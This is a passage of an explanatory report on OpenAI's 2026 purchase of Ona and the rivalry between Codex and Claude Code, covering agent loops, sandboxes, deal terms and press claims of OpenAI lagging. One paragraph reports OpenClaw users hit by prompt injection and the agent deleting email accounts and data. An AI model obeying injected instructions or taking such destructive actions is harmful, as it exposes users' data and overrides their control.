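# OpenAI's acquisition of Ona and the 2026 competition between Codex and Claude Code

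## What is a coding agent, and what were Codex and Claude Code?

Codex and Claude Code are coding agents, which are AI models that use tools to read files, run commands and edit code over many steps to finish a task. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, makes Codex, and its rival Anthropic makes Claude Code. On 11 June 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy Ona, formerly Gitpod, whose software lets agents keep working in the cloud after the user closes their laptop. OpenAI completed the purchase on 10 August. The French technology outlet Clubic saw it as an attempt to catch up with Anthropic in a "war of agents". Whether that is right depends on what the two companies were selling in 2026, who used and paid for it, and why people switched.

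### The agent loop

A language model generates text from text, but cannot open files or run programs by itself. A coding agent combines a model with software that does these things, which developers call a harness. In *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (Kahn, 2026), Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex at OpenAI, defines an agent as a model plus a harness.

The harness and the model take turns. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the sequence for Codex. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions, a list of the available tools and a short note about the machine, such as which folder the user is working in. It sends all of this to the model as one long text, the prompt. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something specific, like run a command. The harness carries out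 any tool call, adds the call and its output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final message.

Claude Code works the same way. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the cycle into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and adds that these phases blend together in practice.

In an invented example, an online shop subtracts a discount twice if the customer presses the button twice, and a developer types "fix the double discount". The shop's code is not in the prompt yet, so the model first replies with a tool call to search the project for the word "discount". The harness runs the search and returns eleven lines in four files. The model then calls a tool to open the most likely file. The prompt now contains the function that subtracts the discount, which never checks whether the discount has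 already been applied. The third call edits the file to add that check, and the fourth runs the shop's automatic tests. One test fails because the gift voucher code relied on calling the same function twice. The harness adds the error message to the prompt, as it did with the earlier results. The model replies with a narrower edit, the harness runs the tests again, and they pass. After six tool calls and perhaps two minutes, the model finishes with an ordinary text reply explaining what was wrong and which lines changed.

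The failed test gave the model a fact about the code that nobody had typed in, and the second edit depended on that fact. But passing tests do not prove that the bug is gone, and the loop has no independent check on when it should end. In Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the loop stops when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. The developer still has to look at the result.

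With a chatbot, the developer does the harness's job by hand. Outcome School's tutorial *How does Claude Code work?* shows the user sitting between the chatbot and the computer, copying and pasting everything from one to the other. Our developer would have to find the right file, paste it into the chat, paste the answer back, run the tests and paste in the error.

Code completion is a narrower kind of help in which the editor suggests the next few lines as the programmer types, and the programmer accepts them or keeps typing. GitHub Copilot got developers used to AI help with writing code, and Cursor showed that an editor built around AI could work, according to *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026) (roughly, "Mocked for a year, why did Codex suddenly take off?"), a history of Codex on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Completion is of little use for the double discount, because the programmer must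 first find the right line, which is half the task.

Longer tasks strain the loop because the harness sends the whole conversation so far with every call. If each step adds 1,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), the harness has sent a total of 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens after *n* steps. For 200 steps that is about 20 million tokens, although the conversation itself is only 200,000 tokens long. Bolin concedes that the data sent grows quadratically, but says that caching keeps the model's computation proportional to the length of the conversation, because the server can reuse its earlier computation as long as the beginning of the prompt stays exactly the same.

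A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take in and produce in one call. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and fill the window, so it needs some way to free up space if it is to work for hours. Codex uses compaction. When the conversation passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter version that preserves the gist, and the loop continues from there.

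### Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic was first, releasing Claude Code in February 2025. It started as a command-line tool, which users operate by typing requests into a terminal, the text window where programmers run commands. It has since expanded to code editors and cloud sessions, according to the research firm Sacra's profile of Anthropic.

OpenAI followed in April 2025 with Codex CLI (for "command-line interface"), which looked almost identical. The reception was unkind, and Huxiu quotes a popular comment under OpenAI's launch video saying that OpenAI had finally realised Anthropic got it right. According to Huxiu, the next year was slow because OpenAI treated Codex almost as a research project and gave it few resources, the tool worked badly on Windows, and developers generally thought Anthropic's models were better with large bodies of code. Some of the evidence for this is thin (YouTube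 comments, a Reddit thread), and Huxiu was writing in June 2026, when Codex had already recovered and hindsight had made the story neater. The order of the launches is not in doubt, though, and it partly explains why observers so readily saw OpenAI as the one catching up.

By January 2026 "Codex" was the name of a family of products. Bolin lists the command-line tool, a cloud version and an extension for the code editor VS Code, all built on one harness. On 2 February OpenAI added a desktop app. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI launches Codex app to bring its coding models*, reported that it let people run several agents at once across different projects, automate repetitive tasks and monitor what the agents were doing. OpenAI also meant it to be easier for people who were not software engineers. (Since July 2026 Codex has been part of the ChatGPT desktop app.)

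The app changed how developers could use the tool. In the command line, a developer mostly talks to one agent and waits for it to finish. In the app, as Huxiu explains, each agent has its own conversation and its own working copy of the code, so two agents can change the same project without overwriting each other's files. The developer can assign tasks, do something else and review the results later. The app at first ran only on Macs, which annoyed many users.

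Both companies saw uses for the loop beyond programming. Sottiaux told Kahn that there is "very little that is specific to coding" in an agent, since a model that can write code can use that code to operate other software, for instance to work through the data in a spreadsheet. In January 2026, Anthropic introduced Cowork, an agent for office work such as spreadsheets, email and calendars. OpenAI's agent for similar work is ChatGPT Work.

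### Why it matters where an agent runs

Where the harness runs hardly matters for the double discount, because the developer is at the desk and the laptop is awake. Now suppose the agent needs six hours to move the entire shop to a new database.

The model runs in a data centre in either case. When someone uses a command-line agent in the ordinary way, the harness runs on their laptop, which also holds the half-edited files, the test database, the programs the harness has started and the record of the job. Bolin describes Codex's requests to OpenAI's servers as stateless, which means that each request contains whatever the model needs to continue and the server does not have to store the previous one. When the laptop goes to sleep, the requests stop and the server cannot continue the work without them, so the six-hour job pauses until someone wakes the laptop.

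The other difficulty is how much an agent can access. A program normally runs with the permissions of the person who started it, and a developer's laptop may hold saved passwords, private email and the keys to the company's servers as well as the code. One example from early 2026 is OpenClaw, an open-source harness that many people ran on their own computers. Kahn reports that some users suffered data breaches after prompt injection, an attack in which someone puts malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. Others found that OpenClaw had deleted email accounts and other data. OpenAI had just hired OpenClaw's creator, and Sottiaux called the tool "a magical experience", but he also said that not everyone should run it on their machine unchecked.

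Codex uses the standard remedy, a sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment that limits what a program or agent inside it can reach. When a conversation begins, the harness gives the model a description of the file permissions and network access, and instructions on when to ask the user before running a command. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only the tool Codex uses to run commands. Other tools, such as those a user connects from outside services, have to enforce their own limits.

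Sandboxes are also awkward for long jobs. If the agent has to ask for permission at step 40 and the developer is at lunch, work stops until the developer comes back. The developer could loosen the limits beforehand so that the agent never needs to ask, but then an unattended agent can access more of a laptop that also holds everything else the developer cares about.

A remote machine eases both problems. It does not go to sleep when the developer leaves, and it contains only what somebody has chosen to put on it. For work that lasts hours or days, it should also be a persistent environment, meaning one that keeps running and keeps its state after the user disconnects. Remote environments are not always persistent, because a cloud service can create a fresh one for each task and delete it afterwards. That is fine for the double discount, but not for a migration that somebody wants to inspect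 one day and resume the next.

To work on a server, the agent needs the project's code, the right versions of its tools and often a connection to the company's internal systems. A bank or a drug company may be unwilling to keep any of that on an AI vendor's servers. In the same interview, about three months before the Ona deal, Sottiaux acknowledged to Kahn that OpenAI still had plenty of work to do on security, managed deployments and on-premises offerings, meaning software that runs on the customer's own infrastructure. Ona sold software for running agents in environments of this kind.

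### The business setting

Companies are the customers most likely to need such arrangements, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were looking to companies, more than to individuals, for their revenue. Nolan wrote in February that Anthropic had positioned itself as a supplier to companies first and consumers second, and Anthropic named Uber, Netflix and Spotify among the large companies using Claude Code. OpenAI still earned more from consumers in the spring, when its chief revenue officer, Dresser, put the business share of revenue at just over 40% in *The next phase of enterprise AI* and expected it to equal the consumer share by the end of the year. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that business revenue had already overtaken consumer revenue, according to a person at the meeting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken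 ChatGPT*. Both companies were also preparing to go public. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the first formal step towards a listing. OpenAI's own confidential filing became public on 8 June, three days before it agreed to buy Ona, as Ghaffary and Lipschultz (2026) reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic*.

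Only Anthropic has gone public so far. It filed its public *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. It began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November after selling shares at $83 each and raising $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI postponed its listing. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, quotes its chief executive in September calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public". By 1 December the company was aiming for the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). In the meantime it was trying to raise up to $20 billion at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had sought $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more in September,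 but investors were less keen than it had hoped.

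## What did OpenAI buy when it acquired Ona?

OpenAI got a company of 79 people, software for running agents in the cloud, and some very large customers. It did not get a new AI model or much revenue. The agent that Ona sold under its own name ran on Anthropic's models, which caused trouble for Ona's customers before the deal closed.

### The terms of the deal

OpenAI announced the purchase on 11 June 2026 and said it would bring Ona's "secure cloud execution and orchestration technology" into Codex. Orchestration software starts, assigns, tracks and stops agents and their environments. The deal still needed approval from regulators, which OpenAI did not name, and the two companies were to stay independent until it closed. Ona's staff would then join OpenAI and work with the Codex team. Ona's chief executive, Landgraf, published a statement the same day, *Ona is joining OpenAI*, and a later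 update to it gives the closing date as 10 August.

Neither company has disclosed the price. One published figure, $450 million to $500 million, is a guess by Arnal Dayaratna, an analyst at the market research firm IDC, quoted in CIO's *OpenAI buys Ona to help rein in AI agents* (2026). IDC put Ona's 2025 revenue at roughly $7 million. Dayaratna supposed that 2026 revenue might be $15 million, which he called generous, or perhaps $10 million or $12 million. He multiplied that by 30, which he treated as a standard acquisition multiple. The result is $300 million to $450 million, so even his most generous assumption only reaches the bottom of his range.

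The multiple is also a guess. Jason Andersen of the research firm Moor Insights & Strategy told CIO that he assumed a fairly high multiple on a small base, but he would not name an amount. The unsigned essay *They Fixed Coding's Oldest Excuse. Then OpenAI Bought The Fix for $500M* (2026) uses the higher figure in its title but attributes it to IDC, so it is not an independent source.

### From Gitpod to Ona

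Gitpod, as Ona was then called, sold cloud development environments, which are ready-made workspaces on remote servers that hold a project's code, tools and settings. Without one, a developer working on an online shop's code, for example, must first set up their own computer with the right version of the programming language, the libraries the shop uses, a test database and various settings. This can take hours or days, and code that works on one developer's machine may still fail on another's. With Gitpod, a developer could open a project from the code-hosting site GitHub with one click and start working in the browser, with the same setup as everyone else on the team.

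Johannes Landgraf and Christian Weichel founded the company in 2020, according to 陳's (2026) report on the Taiwanese site iThome, *OpenAI收購Ona，打造企業AI代理人雲端執行環境*. The Decoder's *OpenAI buys Ona to push Codex toward long-running, autonomous coding tasks* gives the same year and places the founding in Kiel, Germany. According to the unsigned essay, a programmer called Sven Efftinge was working on the idea with Landgraf around 2018, and the public launch was in 2019. Both versions can be right if the product existed before the company did. The essay also lists three funding rounds between 2020 and 2022, totaling $41 million, but cites no sources for them.

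In September 2025 Gitpod renamed itself Ona and rebuilt its product around agents. Ona (2025) described the result as "mission control" for a personal team of software engineering agents. The company argued that the IDE (integrated development environment, the editor in which programmers write and test code) had defined the last era of programming and that agents would define the next.

Supporting agents was a smaller step for Ona than it sounds, because an agent that fixes a company's code needs the same things as a newly hired programmer, and Ona already had software that supplied them. Landgraf quotes an unnamed customer that had brought in Ona to give thousands of external developers a cloud workspace. The customer said agents then became "a much bigger thing than we were expecting".

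The rebuilt product had three parts. Ona Environments were workspaces that could run in Ona's cloud or on the customer's own infrastructure, Ona Agents did the programming, and Ona Guardrails held the access rules and the logs of what people and agents had done. OpenAI's announcement is almost entirely about the workspaces and controls. It covers where agents run, what they can access, and how organisations limit their credentials and record their activity. It doesn't discuss Ona's own agent, presumably because OpenAI already had Codex.

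By then, Ona was also phasing out its original business. In a September 2025 newsletter, it gave pay-as-you-go users of the old product, Gitpod Classic, until 15 October to move (Ona, 2025).

### What Ona's numbers leave out

OpenAI said in its announcement that Ona had helped 2 million developers work in the cloud. This is a cumulative total, and Ona had already used it nine months earlier, when it changed its name from Gitpod. Ona was then describing the cloud development environments it had built over more than five years under the old name, so the figure is poor evidence of how many people were using its agents in June 2026.

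Landgraf gave a more recent figure in his own statement, writing that weekly agent sessions "in production" had grown 13-fold since the beginning of the year. That is fast growth, roughly 12% a week over about 23 weeks, but he did not say how many sessions there were in January. The number could have risen from 100 to 1,300 or from 100,000 to 1.3 million. He also did not define a session, so a two-minute bug fix may count the same as a job that runs overnight. The growth suggests that existing customers were finding uses for the agents or that new customers were arriving, but it does not show that Ona was big.

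Ona's customers are mostly anonymous. Landgraf listed "the oldest bank in the US", one of Europe's largest pharmaceutical companies and one of Asia's largest sovereign wealth funds, and his statement quotes customers without naming them. The unsigned essay names the bank BNY, the education company Pearson and the British investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown, but gives no source. Ona did name one customer in 2025, Kingland, which was due to appear at a live session about how it used the product. Banks are often reluctant to advertise their suppliers, so the anonymity is not suspicious in itself, but it prevents outsiders from asking these customers how many of their programmers use Ona, or for what.

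In September 2025 Ona said that its annualised revenue from enterprise customers had quadrupled in a year and that it had just signed a contract worth nearly eight figures, which would be a little under $10 million. IDC's estimate of Ona's total revenue for 2025 is smaller than that contract. The contract may run for several years, or IDC's estimate may be too low. If IDC is roughly right, a good part of Ona's income may have depended on a single customer.

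Ona's claims about the quality of its agent are weaker. It said the agent had "quickly surpassed Claude Code" within its own engineering team, and that in one week it had co-authored 60% of the code changes the team accepted and written 72% of the lines. InfoQ (2025) repeated these percentages, along with a claim that customers were getting four times as much development work done. The percentages cover only a single week, shortly before a launch, at the company that makes the product. They also measure how much code the agent contributed, and a team can accept a lot of code without getting much done. These weaknesses matter little for judging the acquisition, because the agent was the part of Ona that OpenAI needed least.

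OpenAI seems to have paid mostly for a team that had spent years on a dull and difficult problem, and for software that some cautious institutions had agreed to run. Dayaratna thought OpenAI lacked secure environments of this kind and had faced the usual choice between building and buying them, but he added, "I don't know how good it is, to be honest".

### Landgraf's reasons for selling

Landgraf wrote that he had not been thinking of selling three months earlier. The business was growing, he enjoyed running it, and he had not become an entrepreneur to join another company. He changed his mind after conversations with "Sam, Tibo, and the Codex team". Sam is OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Tibo appears to be Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex.

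He gave two reasons. The first was what the combined company could do for customers. Ona had the controlled cloud environments, while OpenAI had the best models, a more polished product, and research and distribution on a scale that Ona "could never reach alone". He also believed in OpenAI's mission and liked its culture, which he said had chosen "empowerment and opportunity over fear and obligation". That reads like a dig at Anthropic, though he did not name it.

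A founder's statement on the day of a sale is not strong evidence of why he sold, and this one does not mention money. The point about distribution is the easiest to believe, because Ona had 79 employees and OpenAI said that more than 5 million people were using Codex every week. Ona also relied on Anthropic for the models behind its agent while Anthropic sold a competing one, an awkward position that Landgraf did not list among his reasons.

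### What happened to Ona's customers

That dependence became a problem before the sale was complete. In an undated notice, Ona told customers that Anthropic intended to end Ona's access to Claude models within the week and had linked the decision to the planned acquisition. Ona apologised for the short notice and made its changes immediately because it did not want customers' work to depend on an uncertain deadline.

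Anthropic had similarly cut access to Claude a year earlier for Windsurf, another maker of coding tools, after reports that OpenAI was buying it. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan: "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." Kaplan also cited a shortage of computing capacity. Given that precedent, OpenAI and Ona could have foreseen the cut-off when they signed.

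The effect on a customer depended on who supplied the model. Customers on Ona's own cloud who got their model through Ona immediately lost the Anthropic-based agent, which Ona had been calling simply "Ona Agent". Ona moved their existing automations, the repeatable jobs they had set up in advance, to the closest equivalent OpenAI model and told them they did not need to do anything. The jobs would keep running, but a bank that had tested an automation with Claude now had a different model doing the work and would have been wise to test it again.

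Enterprise customers who paid Anthropic directly and supplied their own access key could keep using Claude through Ona's agent. Ona said Anthropic had not asked it to stop this, but it was not confident the arrangement would last and "strongly" recommended moving to Codex. With the acquisition still pending, Ona also continued to let customers run other companies' agents in its environments, including Claude Code.

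This was a clear change from 2025, when Ona had advertised the freedom to choose models, including through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Ona said in the notice that its "commitment to choice will not change", and pointed out that Codex's harness is open source and works with models from several providers. But Ona made that promise while it was still independent, and the decision now belongs to OpenAI. The day after the announcement, the research firm Gartner told software leaders, in a passage quoted by CIO, to weigh the benefits of one vendor's integrated product against the flexibility of staying independent of any vendor. Within two months, some of Ona's customers no longer had that choice.

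It is less clear what Ona's customers have been able to buy since August. In October, the company's website was labeled "Part of OpenAI" and still had links to sign in and contact sales, so existing customers could probably still use the product. The sales link is weak evidence that OpenAI was signing up new customers, and it doesn't show prices or which models customers could use. In June, Landgraf had addressed existing commitments only for the period up to closing.

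### OpenAI's other deals in 2026

Ona was one of several companies that OpenAI bought in the first half of the year, most of which had little to do with Codex. In January, OpenAI bought Torch, a health-care technology company, for around $60 million, according to Quartz (2026). In April it bought Hiro Finance (Built In, *OpenAI to Acquire AI Agent Cloud Platform Ona*) and TBPN, a technology talk show. In *OpenAI acquires TBPN*, a message to staff, the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo (2026) praised the show's editorial instincts and presented the purchase as part of a rethink of how OpenAI communicates.

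OpenAI made two other moves involving agents that were not purchases for Codex. Early in the year it hired the creator of the OpenClaw harness, and on 9 March it agreed to buy Promptfoo, whose tools help large businesses find and fix security problems in AI models during development. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that Promptfoo's technology would go into OpenAI Frontier, a separate platform on which organisations build and manage their own agents. Promptfoo and Ona targeted similar buyers, since a company that worries about where an agent runs will also worry about whether someone can trick it.

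The deal most similar to the Ona acquisition is OpenAI's agreement on 19 March to buy Astral, which makes free tools for Python programmers. Astral's uv tool installs the libraries a project needs, Ruff checks code for mistakes and untidy style, and ty checks that code uses each kind of data consistently. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Acquire Startup Astral, Expanding Push Into Coding* (2026) reported that Astral's team would join Codex, and OpenAI said it planned to keep supporting the open-source tools after the deal closed.

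A coding agent can call these tools as it works. If the online shop is written in Python, the agent can install the shop's libraries with uv, edit the discount function and check the edit with Ruff. Astral gave OpenAI control of tools used in individual steps like these, whereas Ona gave it the machine on which all the steps take place, including those after the developer has gone home.

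## Why did Clubic say that OpenAI was behind Claude?

Clubic published Mathilde Rochefort's *La guerre des agents* on 12 June 2026, the day after OpenAI announced the deal. In the headline, Clubic describes the deal as another acquisition by OpenAI to catch up with Claude, then asks "Est-ce trop tard ?" (is it too late?). This wording takes for granted that OpenAI was behind and bought Ona for this reason, and leaves open only whether the purchase will work.

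Rochefort gives two reasons. She writes that Claude Code had become "la référence" (the standard) in programming and had captured a large share of professional use. She thought Anthropic's lead was even clearer in agents more broadly, citing Cowork. She still sees possible value in the purchase, asking whether agents that keep working after the computer is off could make the difference.

Clubic wrongly says that Ona has 2 million customers. OpenAI gave that figure as the total number of developers Ona had helped over time. If they were all customers, IDC's revenue estimate would mean they paid an average of about $3.50 each in 2025. The mistake makes the deal look like a purchase of users, which would be an obvious way for OpenAI to catch up.

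Clubic gives no figure for its claim about professional use. The words "Claude Code" link to an earlier Clubic article about how much of Anthropic's own code Claude writes, which doesn't show what other companies use. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, had been promoting the same reputation for some time, though it may well have been deserved. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI's Access to Claude Model* reports that Anthropic called Claude Code "the go-to choice for coders" in August 2025, after it cut off OpenAI's access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms.

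### The missing step in the argument

Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Claude Code is the standard for programming and has a large share of professional use.
2. Anthropic is even further ahead in agents for other kinds of work, thanks to Cowork.
3. OpenAI is behind at least partly because it lacks what Ona sells.
4. So OpenAI bought Ona to catch up, perhaps too late.

Rochefort argues from the first two steps. The conclusion also needs the third, because a company can trail its rival for reasons unrelated to where its agents run, such as a worse model, higher prices or a later start.

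Cowork is an awkward example because whatever lead it had when Rochefort was writing in June probably owed little to the ability that OpenAI was buying. In July, Clubic's *Anthropic lance Claude Cowork sur mobile* (2026) reported that Cowork could now continue a task in the background and follow the user from one device to another. In October, *Cowork, l'agent de Claude quitte votre PC* (Legouge, 2026) reported that new tasks on Anthropic's Pro and Max subscriptions would run in Anthropic's cloud, so Claude could keep working with the computer switched off. The option to run new tasks only on the user's own machine disappeared at the same time.

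OpenAI did trail Cowork by release date. Anthropic released Cowork in January, and Fortune (2026) described OpenAI's Codex desktop app of 2 February as following a similar application from Anthropic.

The third step is more plausible for large companies. Codex already had a cloud version, but a bank that will not let its code leave its own systems cannot use an agent that runs on OpenAI's servers. Ona gave OpenAI a way to serve such a bank. The press coverage of the deal mostly left out how many such banks there are and how many had chosen Claude for this reason.

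### Five ways to be behind

"Behind" can refer to at least five things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

| Behind in | Evidence that would bear on it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Features | What each agent could do on a given date, from documentation and independent trials | Companies announce features before they ship them, and customers may not want them |
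| Users | People active in the same week, counted in the same way | Each company writes its own definition, and not all users are programmers |
| Developers' preference | Surveys and side-by-side trials among people who have used both | Many developers use whatever their employer has bought |
| Revenue | Income from the coding agent over the same period | One subscription may cover both an agent and a chatbot |
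| Company contracts | How many companies pay, how much, and whether they renew | Many companies buy from both, and a small pilot counts as a customer |

Which company is behind depends on which row of the table is used. Suppose a bank buys Claude Code for its 4,000 programmers and 1,000 of them open it in a given week, while 5,000 students use Codex on a free plan. Codex has five times as many users that week, but Anthropic has all the revenue and the only contract. Some of the bank's programmers may prefer Codex and use it at home, but they can't install it at work.

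Clubic's word "référence" refers to preference or reputation, and its "large share" refers to professional users. OpenAI bought a feature to help it win company contracts. The article moves between these senses of being behind without marking the change.

Other outlets made narrower claims but documented them no better. Techzine wrote that Anthropic "dominated" long-running work inside enterprises, which is the work Ona was built for, and that OpenAI therefore felt it had to strike back. Checking this would require knowing how many hours-long or days-long jobs companies give to each vendor's agent. Only the vendors and their customers can count those jobs, and Techzine gives no figures. The Decoder wrote that Claude Code "is considered the leader" for long coding tasks, without saying who considers it so. Both outlets were repeating a common opinion in the same week, so their reports are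 not independent evidence for it.

Techzine also called Codex's five million weekly users impressive, given an estimate of 47 million developers worldwide. That would be more than a tenth of all developers, but OpenAI says a growing number of Codex users are not developers, so the two figures do not measure the same group. Still, the passage shows that one article can describe OpenAI as trailing in one sense and doing very well in another.

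*OpenAI Acquires Ona to Make Codex Safer for Enterprise Developers* (Curry, 2026) separated the two most clearly. Curry thought Anthropic led in the enterprise market, while recent updates to Codex had drawn many programmers back to OpenAI. As evidence for the second claim, he cites Codex's growth from 4 million weekly users in mid-May to more than 5 million in June, but this doesn't show that the new users had come back from Claude. He also cites a report by The Information that usage was growing 5% a day. At that rate the number of users would almost quadruple in four weeks, so the figure must measure something else, perhaps the amount of work people gave the agent, or a short burst of growth.

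### The same story in February and March

By June, the idea that OpenAI was chasing Anthropic was several months old. When OpenAI launched Frontier, its agent-management platform, on 5 February, Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026) described the launch as a move to compete with Anthropic and Google, both "viewed as more competitive" in enterprise adoption. It credited Claude Code and Cowork with securing Anthropic's place among businesses.

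OpenAI announced the Astral deal in March. That same day, a news report reposted as LexisNexis' *OpenAI to buy Python toolmaker and revamp ChatGPT* (2026) presented the purchase as an attempt to gain share from Anthropic in coding tools. Invezz's *OpenAI acquires Astral* (2026) asked in its headline whether the deal was "enough to catch up with Anthropic's Claude". Clubic's headline three months later is almost the same, but about Ona instead of Astral.

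Journalists gave the same explanation for OpenAI's deals for a management platform, a set of Python tools and a cloud workspace company, which was that OpenAI was behind. They could have been right each time, since a company that is behind will try several things at once. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI wanted Ona rather than a better code editor or another team of model researchers.

The best evidence that OpenAI's own leaders thought they were behind comes from the March coverage. Fidji Simo, then the company's chief of applications, called the competition from Anthropic a "wake-up call", according to Invezz, and urged staff to concentrate on winning back developers and business customers. The Wall Street Journal had just reported that she had told an all-hands meeting about plans to refocus OpenAI on coding and enterprise users and scale back other areas. This is much stronger evidence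 than a journalist's impression, because executives don't usually exaggerate a rival's success to their own staff, though they may do so to get them to accept cuts. But Simo was talking about customers, and in March Codex had only about 2 million weekly users. It had more than 5 million by the time OpenAI announced the Ona deal.

### What Gartner and other analysts thought OpenAI was responding to

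Gartner made the most specific case that OpenAI was catching up. In a note quoted by CIO, it said the purchase "appears to be" a response to a change Anthropic made in May 2026. Anthropic had begun letting companies that use Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents, host the agents' sandboxes themselves. By Gartner's account, OpenAI was a few weeks behind on one feature.

The serious talks must have come after mid-March, judging by Landgraf's account of when he first considered selling, but they could have begun before or after Anthropic's change. Anthropic's change may have hurried OpenAI along, but it is unlikely to have been the original reason for the acquisition, because Sottiaux's interview shows that OpenAI already knew about the gap in early March.

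Tom Findling, the chief executive of Conifers.ai, told CIO that he saw the deal as an effort to make Codex ready for large companies "before Anthropic gets too far ahead". He thought OpenAI lacked "plumbing" such as access controls, audit trails and persistent workspaces, but did not need help with writing code. Jeremy Roberts of Info-Tech Research Group also thought OpenAI might be falling behind Anthropic, and called Ona a boring company, "but not in a bad way".

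Jason Andersen of Moor Insights & Strategy is the analyst who sounds most like Clubic. He told CIO that Anthropic and Claude Code "are winning right now", but added that the deal was not about today's market. He was thinking of Microsoft and other established suppliers, which were building tools to manage and control code inside large companies and could plug in whichever model they liked. In his account, large customers wanted more governance and security than either Codex or Claude Code could provide, which left both OpenAI and Anthropic "on the outside looking in". Without a better offer for enterprise developers, each would be "just another model that could be easily replaced". If Andersen is right, OpenAI was behind Anthropic but both were behind the established suppliers, so catching up with Claude would not be enough.

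### Trust and the stock market

The Next Web's *OpenAI acquires Ona to run Codex agents inside the customer’s own cloud* focuses mostly on trust. It describes the deal as a pitch to "nervous IT departments", in which OpenAI supplies the intelligence and the customer keeps its data, credentials and audit trail.

The two companies' own statements support this reading most directly. OpenAI wrote that capable models are "only one part" of what organisations need once they move from experiments to everyday use. Landgraf explained that people think large companies are slow, but "the cost of being wrong is high" because a bad change can break a customer's workflow, expose private data or violate a policy. An agent that works twice as fast is of little use to a bank that has to check everything it touched. Both companies were promoting their products, and saying that they sell trust flatters them,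 but the explanation matches what Ona made.

OpenAI also said that it and Ona already had "multiple shared customers". Some of the institutions that might use Ona's technology with Codex were therefore already paying OpenAI, and part of the aim may have been to sell them more rather than to win them from Anthropic.

The Next Web adds a second motive. News of OpenAI's filing for a stock market listing had come out the same week, and both Codex's revenue and its credibility with large companies "feed an investor story". Clubic had suggested something similar on 8 June. Its *Le chatbot est mort* (2026) reported on OpenAI's plan to turn ChatGPT into a "super app" with agents and coding tools, and attributed the change of direction mainly to financial pressure ahead of the listing. Clubic's headline four days later gave Claude as the explanation instead.

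The evidence for the investor motive is mostly that the listing and the acquisition came in the same week. This is weak evidence, because both take a lot of preparation and could easily have coincided by chance. Ona's revenue was also far too small to affect OpenAI's accounts, so the acquisition could only have helped by making the case to investors more convincing, for example by showing how OpenAI would get cautious companies to pay for agents. That is possible, but neither company's announcement contains evidence for or against it.

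### Would Ona tie customers to Codex?

Some writers thought OpenAI wanted to control the layer beneath the model, meaning the place where agents run and the software that directs them. The Context's *Two OpenAI moves in one week* argues that customers can replace one model with another because the gap between the best models has narrowed, especially in code. A company that wants to keep its customers therefore needs to offer something harder to replace. The article suggests two possibilities, the environment where the agent runs and the daily routine of the people who use it.

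Ona would give OpenAI the first. For the second, The Context points to Codex for Open Source, a programme OpenAI launched at about the same time. It gives selected maintainers of important free software six months of ChatGPT Pro, which includes Codex, along with credits for their projects. By the end of the six months, maintainers may have built their code review and release preparation around Codex.

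*OpenAI compra Ona* (2026), a Spanish blog post written by TIC's en la Web for small businesses and agencies, is more hostile. It argues that OpenAI is selling "control" while making it hard to leave, because customers build up workflows, credentials and days of context around Codex. It also points out that OpenAI was addressing two very different groups. A bank can run agents in its own cloud account and inspect the logs, but the owner of a small online shop will press "accept", trust OpenAI's sandbox and get none of the control that the announcement emphasised.

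Mozilla AI's *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* describes a related problem with OpenAI's Responses API, which programmers use to send work to the company's models. Customers cannot move the record of a long job to another vendor if it is stored on the first vendor's infrastructure in a form that nobody else can read. Mozilla AI advises developers to keep their own record and treat the vendor's as a temporary convenience. It also acknowledges the benefit, crediting this kind of stored state with a "triple-digit" improvement on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3.

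How much of this applies to Ona depends on what a departing customer could keep. For example, a bank's agent might have spent three weeks moving an old payments system to new software. With customer-controlled execution, the code and the half-converted database would stay in the bank's own cloud account if it dropped OpenAI. The bank would lose the orchestration, and it would probably also have to rewrite the instructions it had refined for Codex and rebuild the access rules it had set up in Ona's software. So the bank would depend less on OpenAI for its data and machines than if the agent ran on OpenAI's own servers, but it would still depend on OpenAI for nearly everything that directs the work. OpenAI acknowledges this division in its announcement, which says that OpenAI will provide "the intelligence and orchestration".

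Anthropic, not OpenAI, ended Ona's access to Claude before the deal closed. Ona easily switched its customers' automations to OpenAI models, which suggests that replacing a model can be technically simple, as The Context assumed. This is only a partial test, since Ona did not report how well the jobs ran afterwards.

OpenAI later did much the same to a competitor. According to Forkast, on 28 August it invoked a change-of-control clause to stop supplying models to the code editor Cursor, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's maker. The cut-off date was 12 November. OpenAI cited past contract violations by Elon Musk's companies, so competition may not have been the only reason.

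These episodes are evidence against the claim that models have become interchangeable. If customers could replace Claude or OpenAI's models without losing anything, withholding them would do a rival little harm. The episodes also show that a company can lose its choice of model when someone buys its supplier, even without technical lock-in.

### Which explanations can be true together?

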